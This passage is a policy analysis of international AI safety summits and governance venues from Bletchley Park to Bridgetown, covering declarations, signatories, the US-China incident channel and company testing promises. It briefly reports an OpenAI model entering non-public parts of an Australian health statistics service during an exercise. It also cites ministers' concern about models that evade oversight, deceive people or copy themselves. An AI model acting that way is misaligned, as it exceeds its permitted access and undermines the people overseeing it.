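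The Panel's most important finding for a summit host is its estimate that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that pace, this capacity would grow between 2.7 and 5.7 times in the ten months between the Dialogue's two sessions. A yearly meeting worsens a dilemma the Panel described for governments, which need scientific evidence before they act but may find that it is too late once the evidence is clear.

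Shorter publications can help a little. The Panel is preparing briefs on AI and the environment, on child safety and on which governance instruments work. On 22 November it published one on capacity-building, in which it reported that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Countries that test models in their own languages can find failures that the developers missed.

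Bengio and Ressa deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. The choice is defensible, because a government that dislikes a recommendation can use it as an excuse to dismiss the findings too. But it leaves nobody in the UN arrangement responsible for turning the findings into a proposal, since the Dialogue's task is only to discuss them. Guterres ended up making a proposal himself in November.

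The co-chairs' restraint has not settled whether the Panel is independent. A week after the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published an article in Tech Policy Press, which Brookings lists among its references. The article's title stated that the report "does not establish its independence". A panel that recommends nothing can still face pressure over which risks it studies or how it words its conclusions. Better evidence of independence would be how it handles members' conflicts of interest, who pays for the work and who can change a draft.

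The Panel has a three-year remit, so it will outlast the Dialogue unless governments extend the Dialogue. After May 2027, the Panel could be publishing annual reports with no worldwide meeting to discuss them.

### What Bridgetown called for and what it agreed

Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The UN expected about 150 participants, some online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the Scientific Panel. The United States was to send a senior diplomat. China's expected participants were experts, who can explain their government's position but usually cannot make commitments on its behalf. Macron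 and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, addressed the summit by video.

The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text. Guterres used the summit to urge UN members to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wants the framework to include:

- shared safety measures, with clear safeguards and standards;
- common approaches to testing;
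- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support for countries that could not put these into practice alone.

He also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from each other's failures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop the framework within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said countries could use it to build up their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Much of this resembles the Call for Control that Finland and Norway launched in September. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, up from 20 states at the start.

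The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's summary. Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and sought support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

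Asking mainly for investment at a safety summit matches the ranking that governments gave before the Global Dialogue. There is also a safety argument for investment. A global system for reporting AI incidents would do little for a country that has nobody to act on the reports, and Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams while low-income countries have six.

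Mottley wanted more power for the buyers of AI. She said a country's ability to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of sale. She also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. Barbados alone may not have the bargaining power to get such terms. Macron also suggested making market access conditional on accepting the principles of his Paris Call, the declaration of 9 November.

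Governments appear to have agreed on very little in Bridgetown. UN News and Xinhua describe calls and proposals, but neither mentions a government that accepted the framework, promised money or set a date for talks. Guterres had about five weeks left in office, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year target.

Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world has a seat. But he admitted that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped to deal with power moving from states to a few companies. Both points seem right. The UN is a good place to ask for a framework, but writing one there is slow.

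### A summit run by one country

A country can host an AI summit without anyone's permission and devote the whole meeting to one subject. But other countries have no duty to attend, sign or follow up.

The New Delhi summit shows what a national host can achieve. It was the first in the series held in a developing country, which gave it a better claim to represent the world than Bletchley Park or Paris had. According to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, the United States endorsed the declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, when it had warned about regulation. China also endorsed the declaration, and none of the smaller groups could have obtained both signatures.

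The New Delhi declaration required almost nothing of its signatories, who stopped short of concrete commitments, as TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reported. Analysts had expected this because the summit's focus was so broad and the promises at earlier meetings had been vague. The weak wording surely helped secure the American signature, though it is hard to say how much. New Delhi therefore offers little evidence that a host could get both powers to sign something demanding.

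### The G7 at Évian

The G7's leaders already meet every year, so a host can add AI to the agenda instead of arranging a separate summit. France held the 2026 meeting at Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June and invited AI executives, the first G7 host to do so. The guest list included representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, Salesforce and several start-ups. The leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with technology executives over a working lunch. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as partner countries.

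The leaders adopted nine declarations. One called for a safer digital space for minors, with age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The leaders also wanted advanced economies to move from separate national rules towards a compatible framework. Apart from child safety, the AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

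Child safety is a sensible subject for a first agreement, since few governments or companies want to oppose it in public. But agreement on child safety is weak evidence that the G7 could agree on limits for frontier AI.

The group's small size did not guarantee continuity either. The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 project from 2023, has a framework for companies to report how they manage AI risks. The framework was updated in May 2026, around the time the G7 digital ministers met, but the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it.

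China's absence limits what the G7 can do, and many other countries would have little reason to adopt the group's standards. But the G7 includes the home governments of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral. If its members agreed on a common way to share information about incidents, the agreement would cover a large part of frontier AI development.

### The Chinese and American groups

China and the United States have each been building their own group. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, which is likely to have its headquarters in the city. Asia Times (2026) counted 28 partners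 for China, mainly from the Global South, presumably the same group without China.

Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Safety has some place in China's wider programme, since an action plan from the same conference lists security governance among its eight areas. But the main attraction for members is probably access to Chinese technology and expertise, which would appeal to countries that put capacity-building first in the UN consultations.

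The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement there in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

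The State Department plans to fund Pax Silica through three cooperative agreements, with amounts ranging from $1 million to $50 million, for a system that would speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals by recording where they came from. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test the system first.

Both groups formed faster than the Global Dialogue. Pax Silica gathered its 24 signatories in about six months, and the Chinese organisation went from proposal to signing ceremony in a year, whereas almost two years passed between the Global Digital Compact and the Dialogue's first session. Groups can agree more easily when they leave out the main rival or offer members something they want.

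Both groups are more likely to last than the New Delhi Declaration, judging by staff, money or a duty to report. But neither exists mainly to make frontier AI safer, and a safety agreement in either would leave out one of the two countries that matter most. A host can still learn from them that governments join quickly when membership brings benefits.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

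The United States and China also began to talk directly about AI in 2026. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Xi then visited Washington for a three-day summit. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for AI incidents.

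*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government's version refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

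On 10 November, Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would justify an alert or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two sides might start by exchanging non-sensitive technical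 information, although distrust could hinder even that.

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about an event like this. The bilateral channel would not require either country to tell Australia.

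Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their public positions remained far apart. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

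As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other but have not published rules for doing either. They had promised a further exchange by the end of November, but it is unclear whether officials held one or whether the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen took its place. The presidents should have another chance to talk this month at the G20 summit in Miami, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected them to meet.

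Bessent's agenda and Guterres's requests in Bridgetown both cover testing advanced models and sharing information about serious incidents. The American government will discuss these subjects with China but rejects global rules on them. This is partly because exchanging best practices demands much less than independent oversight, but the venue seems to matter too. In bilateral talks, the United States deals with its only close competitor and can leave whenever it likes, and no third country gets a say over American companies.

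### Matching the venue to the aim

A shared assessment of risk does not need a new venue, because the Scientific Panel already has a mandate from the General Assembly and about two years left to run. A host that wants a better assessment could offer the Panel data, staff or test results.

Incident reporting suits a summit run by one country, because the host can make it the only subject and companies can sign alongside governments. The host should first ask Washington and Beijing which incidents they intend to report to each other. If they publish a definition, other governments could adopt it instead of creating a competing one. If they refuse, the host could draft a definition with the G7 countries, whose leaders discussed incident sharing at Évian, and invite China to comment. The UN would then be the best place to extend the system to countries with no response teams.

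Choosing a venue for negotiating red lines is harder. The UN could give a prohibition the widest legitimacy, but Trump's opposition to global rules makes American support unlikely for now. A prohibition needs both the United States and China, but the G7 doesn't include China and the Chinese organisation doesn't include the United States. The understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons came from a meeting between an American and a Chinese president, and the next prohibition that binds both countries may well start the same way. A summit host could help by asking the two governments to let others join whatever they agree. Whether a small group should negotiate first and admit others later depends partly on who is invited.

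The Chinese organisation is a useful precedent for a standing body. A group of willing governments could sign a founding agreement within about a year and let others join later, without waiting for the General Assembly. The new body would have less legitimacy than a UN body at first, and it would need to give the United States or China a reason to join. Chatham House thinks Britain is well placed to rally middle powers behind the more modest aim of making different countries' AI rules compatible. It cites Britain's strong safety research, its membership of Pax Silica, and its ability to talk to the United States, China and the countries of the Commonwealth.

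Britain will also lead the G20 in 2027, which makes Burnham's plan more promising, despite its late date. The G20 includes the United States, China and large developing countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa, and it is small enough for leaders to bargain in person. But it works by consensus, so a single government could block any text on AI. Burnham would need to word any text on testing and incidents so that Trump does not regard it as global regulation.

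## Choosing the guests and agreeing a text

Unlike the G20, the AI summits do not need consensus. If a government refuses to sign a declaration, the host can publish it without that government's name. The host still has to weigh demanding wording against the signatures it could lose, which gives every government whose signature matters some say over the text.

Hosts therefore need to settle the guest list and the text together. Governments as a group rank capacity-building above safety, so a host that invites a hundred countries and only then drafts a text on frontier AI will probably end up with a text on other priorities.

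### How negotiators settle the text in advance

Diplomats and experts usually work out a summit text over several weeks. They put brackets around the passages they can't agree on and leave those for the leaders, as the online news magazine Worldcrunch explained after the Paris summit. At the AI summits, the sherpas and their staff do this work, so the document is normally almost finished when the leaders arrive.

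Britain did not name the prime minister's representatives for the Bletchley Park summit, Jonathan Black and Matthew Clifford, until 10 August 2023, less than twelve weeks before it opened. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's briefing from the same day, listed what was still open: the date, the guest list, whether China could come, and what concrete result the government wanted. Twenty-eight countries nevertheless agreed on a declaration in time. Three months can evidently be enough to agree a short text without hard obligations, but this case is little guide to how long a demanding one would take.

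Late drafts of the two most recent declarations differ little from the final texts. The EU's Council secretariat sent member states the Paris draft three days before that summit opened (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). Only one sentence differs in substance from the final version. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in the final text they only take note of discussions in other forums.

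The New Delhi text changed even less. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft from 10 February, nine days before the date on the final declaration. The wording of the two is the same apart from small corrections of grammar and spelling. The draft leaves the number of countries blank and lists the endorsers as A, B and C.

India had planned to release the declaration on Friday 20 February but waited another day to collect more endorsements. "We are just trying to maximise the number," said the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 signatories by then and hoped for over 80.

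Anyone who wants a specific promise in a declaration has to get it into the draft weeks before the summit. If a minister proposes a stronger sentence in the final days, dozens of governments would have to clear the text again, and few hosts would risk that.

If a text is settled early and a government then changes, the new government may not accept it. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, so the French sherpas had presumably done much of their negotiating with the previous American administration.

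### Bletchley Park: one text with China and one without

Britain capped attendance at Bletchley Park at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. With so few places, China's invitation drew a lot of attention. Former prime minister Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, to reconsider it and to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). In a written answer (UK Parliament, 2023), the government described its general approach as protecting British institutions, aligning with partners and engaging China where that served the national interest.

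An agreement on the risks of frontier AI is worth much less without China, but governments may not want to discuss the testing of their own companies' models in front of a rival. Britain dealt with this by holding two meetings. On 1 November all the delegations met, and the government published the Bletchley Declaration. On 2 November Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of leaders and senior ministers, including the US vice president and the president of the European Commission.

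Britain didn't list China among the "like-minded" participants on the second day, and the Chinese delegate, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, was missing from the group photograph. The next day the Chinese ministry said that Wu had attended, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had explained beforehand that "there are some sessions where we have like-minded countries working together". Reuters also considered another possible explanation, that Wu held a lower rank than the others in the room.

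The second meeting produced a separate text on governments and developers working together to test AI models. Ten countries and the EU supported it, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not support it, and its ministry declined to say why. Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said it would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong". That is fair for the general declaration, but the sceptics were right about the testing text, which would have required more of China.

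The general declaration contains the strongest description of AI risk that the United States and China have both signed at any of these summits. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories acknowledged that:

- the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional;
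- the danger could come from people misusing a model or from a model that its developers fail to control;
- cybersecurity and biotechnology were especially worrying areas, and frontier AI could also worsen disinformation;
- nobody fully understood these models' capabilities, which made the risks hard to predict.

The countries' commitments were much weaker than their account of the risks. They agreed to identify risks together and build their own policies, and accepted that approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. They encouraged developers to be transparent but did not require it. Their firmest promises were to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

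The guest list probably explains much of the remaining wording. The text mentions the digital divide and the UN's development goals, which mattered to the developing countries present. It also recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which would reassure governments worried about burdening their companies. With 28 countries to satisfy, Britain could give several groups a sentence they wanted without weakening the passage on catastrophic harm, the summit's actual subject.

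### Seoul: two texts and a promise that lapsed

People often confuse the two main government texts from Seoul. Leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration by video on 21 May 2024, and ministers agreed to the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. When CSIS later compared the summits, it listed only 11 signatories for Seoul, the number for the leaders' declaration.

The text of the AI Seoul Summit (2024) lists those 11 as the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They were the same 11 that had backed the testing statement on the second day at Bletchley Park. In less than seven months, a stable inner group had formed that included most of the countries with advanced AI companies or research, but not China or India.

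The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names twenty-seven countries and the EU, a wider group than the one behind the leaders' declaration. China signed neither text and does not appear to have given a public reason. In the leaders' declaration, as the UK government published it, the signatories called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", which China would have been very unlikely to sign. But the phrase is missing from the Ministerial Statement, whose signatories include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so it can't explain China's absence there.

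A country that doesn't sign a statement doesn't always object to it. Brazil and Ireland had also joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Ministerial Statement, and it is hard to see what Ireland would have objected to in a text that the EU supported. Mexico and New Zealand signed at Seoul although they had not been in the original Bletchley group.

The Ministerial Statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration in describing specific dangers. Besides warning about chemical and biological weapons, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying or adapting itself without human permission. They also accepted that governments had a role in setting up frameworks to manage such risks.

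Its most ambitious passage concerned risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable precautions. Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify these thresholds and to define which capabilities could make a model that dangerous. They wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit.

The ministers said they had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". They did not promise to adopt any thresholds, or even to finish the proposals. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* made the promise sound firmer, announcing that the countries would "set red lines on AI risk".

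The next two summits produced no public result on thresholds. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions them, although the Paris signatories praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Officials may have exchanged ideas in private. The only public definitions of danger left were the companies' own, in the safety frameworks that developers had promised separately at Seoul.

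The promise probably lapsed because ministers did not name a government, institute or official to write the proposals. In the same statement, they looked forward to the final version of the international scientific report, which was also due before Paris. That report had a chair and a team of experts, and it came out about a week before the summit. Both projects had the same deadline and the same indifferent next host, so staffing is the most likely reason that only one was finished. The scientific report was also easier to write, because experts could describe disagreements that governments would have had to settle in order to set thresholds.

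### Paris: why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

France brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS judged that this made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment. The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Six countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration are not among the signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

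China signed the text. It sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a more senior delegate than it had sent to Bletchley Park, and announced that it had set up its own counterpart to the safety institutes. Vance left the room at the official dinner just before Zhang was due to speak.

The statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and international cooperation. Its concrete projects are a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on the job market. The signatories said that harnessing AI depended on "Trust and Safety", but the only work they promised in the same paragraph was on the integrity of information and the transparency of AI. They did not repeat the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm. CSIS went slightly too far in finding that the concept of AI safety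 seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President Vance's speech is the best public evidence of the administration's thinking. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also told countries that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported, in an evident reference to China.

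The new administration had plenty to object to in the wording. The title called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet", and the text supported gender equality and the UN's new AI bodies. Those phrases were in the draft three days before the summit, and France kept them. It is unclear whether removing them would have satisfied the administration. Worldcrunch argued that the real disagreement was over worldview, and a milder title would not have changed Vance's mind about European regulation.

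People found Britain's explanation hard to believe. Downing Street said that the statement did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Officials denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Five months later, in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) repeated both complaints and added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

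Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the statement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that Britain refused to sign because it wanted to stay close to the United States and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU.

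The official complaint has some basis. The statement has almost nothing on national security, partly because a footnote in the draft limited it to civil uses of AI. But the same footnote described this as the approach of previous summits, and Britain had hosted one of those and signed at both. The following year, Britain endorsed a text in New Delhi with even less on governance and security, which also counts against the official explanation. In both years it made the same choice as the United States. Two decisions are not much evidence, and ministers may have thought the New Delhi text too mild to be worth refusing, but Tasioulas's explanation fits the record better than Downing Street's.

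### New Delhi: everyone signs

The final list of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration has 92 names, one more than on 24 February 2026. The text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are not on the list.

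The terms "safety", "risk" and "human rights" do not appear in the declaration. The section that comes closest to discussing safety is called "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the endorsers described secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a foundation for public trust and economic benefits, and agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised voluntary measures led by industry and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices.

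Some press reports made the declaration sound more cautious than it is. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP story carried by Free Malaysia Today, described the declaration's tone as cautious on dangers ranging from misinformation to devastating new pathogens. The declaration names none of those dangers, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

This helps to explain the American signature. A day before India released the declaration, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he also warned countries against international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that deprived them of their self-determination. The declaration plainly leaves countries their self-determination, though many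 critics would call it purely symbolic.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that the endorsement might reveal some American openness to voluntary cooperation. The wording partly supports this. India left out the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and any mention of the UN, and added a phrase about respecting national sovereignty, so the administration could sign without changing its position on anything. It also signed a separate declaration with India favouring an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", which was closer to what it wanted.

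Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, told AFP that the declaration's wide support, above all from the United States, showed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved". In *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found "gaping silences" in the declaration and asked whether the declaration would end up as a ceremonial footnote. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical, calling the summit's commitments "not completely inconsequential". He wanted countries to turn voluntary agreements into binding ones, which would be easier if the text were more specific.

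### Whether more signatures mean a weaker text

Kak's criticism implies that the more governments sign a text, the less it requires of them. At first sight, the record of the four summits fits this rule fairly well.

| Text | Signatories | Notable absences | Most specific obligation | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | Support a research network on frontier AI safety | Next meeting in 2024 |
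| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India | Cooperation between AI safety institutes | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Ireland | Develop proposals for risk thresholds | Before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | Launch a public-interest AI platform and observatories | None |
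| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria, Türkiye | None; endorsers take note of voluntary projects | None |

The two texts with the most signatories cover frontier AI the least. But five texts are a small sample, and other things changed at the same time. France and India wanted a large event about investment and the spread of AI, so they would probably have written less about catastrophic risk even with thirty guests. The American government also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits.

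Which countries signed is better evidence than how many did. Twenty-six of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in 2026, which doesn't contain the word "safety". The addition of sixty-odd countries can't fully explain the change, because the original members could have insisted on their earlier language and evidently didn't.

The most specific promise, the threshold plan, came from 27 countries and the EU. The smallest group, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, set no deadline. However, the leaders' plan to link the safety institutes has produced a concrete result, while the threshold plan has not.

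The Call for Control, a text from outside the series, is a clearer exception to the rule. It asks for mandatory testing before release, a stronger demand than any in the five summit texts. Yet by November 2026 it had more signatories than three of them. Its supporters could agree to this demand partly because few of them host a frontier developer and the United States did not join.

The number of governments that sign matters less than which ones the host insists on including. Britain insisted that both the United States and China sign its main text, which described the risks strongly but imposed weak obligations. France kept its wording, and the United States did not sign. India wanted nearly every government to sign, and its declaration gave none of them much reason to object. Only two of the five texts, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, have both American and Chinese signatures,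 and neither contains a duty that a government could be shown to have broken.

The text also affects who signs. In New Delhi the text was finished first, and India then sought as many signatures as possible. Vague texts attract signatures, so a host who judges success by their number has a reason to keep the text vague. Anyone judging a summit should look at what the most reluctant important government agreed to do and ignore the number of signatures.

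A host should therefore ask the indispensable governments early which phrases they could not sign. Some of those phrases will be decorative, and the host can drop them with little loss. If a government objects to the central obligation, the host should consider a second text for those willing to accept it, as Britain did with testing at Bletchley Park. A second text makes the summit look less united, but it avoids reducing everyone's promise to what one government will accept.

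### Small groups and universal membership

The main argument for a small group is that a few countries are home to nearly all the leading frontier AI developers and can regulate them on their own. A small group can also discuss confidential test results and bargain directly. The inner group from Bletchley Park and Seoul is a reasonable example, because it went from a statement on testing to a plan for linking safety institutes in less than seven months.

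The main objection is that such a group lacks legitimacy, because frontier AI will affect people everywhere and a few rich countries would be setting the terms for them. Secretary-General Guterres made this argument in Paris. According to the United Nations, he said that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few", warned of a world divided into AI "haves" and "have-nots", and offered the UN as an inclusive platform.

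The Chinese delegation had made a similar point at Bletchley Park, urging more representation of developing countries in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. China has an interest in saying so, since a wider membership would dilute Western influence. But the guest list supported its argument, as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 28 signatories.

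The Bletchley Park summit also left out civil society groups and smaller companies, while the heads of the largest technology companies had places. More than 100 civil society organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in a letter organised partly by Britain's trade union federation, PoliticsHome reported. This version of the objection is that a meeting of ministers and frontier developers is likely to spend more time on what those companies might build than on how employers or the police use AI today.

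Defenders of small groups can reply that universal membership hasn't yet benefited developing countries much. At the private discussion that Brookings helped to organise after the Global Dialogue in Geneva, more than one participant saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. But participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing efforts instead of creating new frameworks.

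China's own organisation shows why claims of inclusiveness need checking. Participants in the same discussion noted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as an alternative to an exclusive club, had no Western members and few African ones. Some thought it was more concerned with appearances than with producing clear commitments.

Another reply is that small groups can let others join later, as New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. This solves only part of the problem, because a country that joins later accepts a text it had no chance to change. That may not bother New Zealand, but it would matter a good deal to a country whose access to AI depended on the terms.

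After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to AI summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN's work and other existing commitments. That would have settled the question of legitimacy, but it would have meant relying on forums whose members have not yet negotiated any limits on frontier AI.

How many countries should write the rules depends on who has to carry them out. If governments agree to test models before release, developers and their home governments have to do the work, and a group of ten or twenty countries can reasonably write the rules. The legitimacy objection is much stronger when an agreement would restrict who may buy advanced chips or models, because the countries it shuts out would bear the burden. Incident reporting falls between the two. The home governments have to make companies report, but a country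 whose hospitals or banks a model might damage has a fair claim to help decide when it must be told.

A small summit can give outsiders some influence over the text before it is final. Proposals to split the series into two tracks, one narrow and one broad, have a similar aim. The easiest method is to send the draft to governments that are not invited while negotiators are still settling disputed wording. Some of their comments would be about money and training, which may not fit in a text on safety. Others could improve the draft, especially on languages and uses of AI that the developers' home countries rarely test.

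## Getting promises from AI companies and checking them

A declaration between governments does not bind the companies that build frontier AI. These companies decide what to train and when to release it, and they are usually the first to learn that a test has gone wrong. So a summit host who wants testing or incident reports also needs promises from the companies, and a way for outsiders to check whether the companies kept them.

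### Testing before release

The testing statement from the second day at Bletchley Park was the first such promise in the summit series. Britain issued it as a chair's summary, so no company signed up to a specific duty. The governments and companies attending agreed that both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. They did not settle which models this covered, how long before release testers would get access, or what a company would do if testers found something alarming.

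Governments gained access to companies' models slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that the British safety institute was still struggling to test most leading companies' models before release, with Google DeepMind the main exception. At the Seoul summit the next month, companies again agreed to give access, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a commentary by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. That August the American safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the joint British and American tests followed in the autumn, a year after the Bletchley Park summit.

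The promise eventually had some effect, but only after officials negotiated separate agreements with individual companies. A summit host could save much of that year by bringing a model access agreement for companies to sign, covering how long testing lasts and who sees the results.

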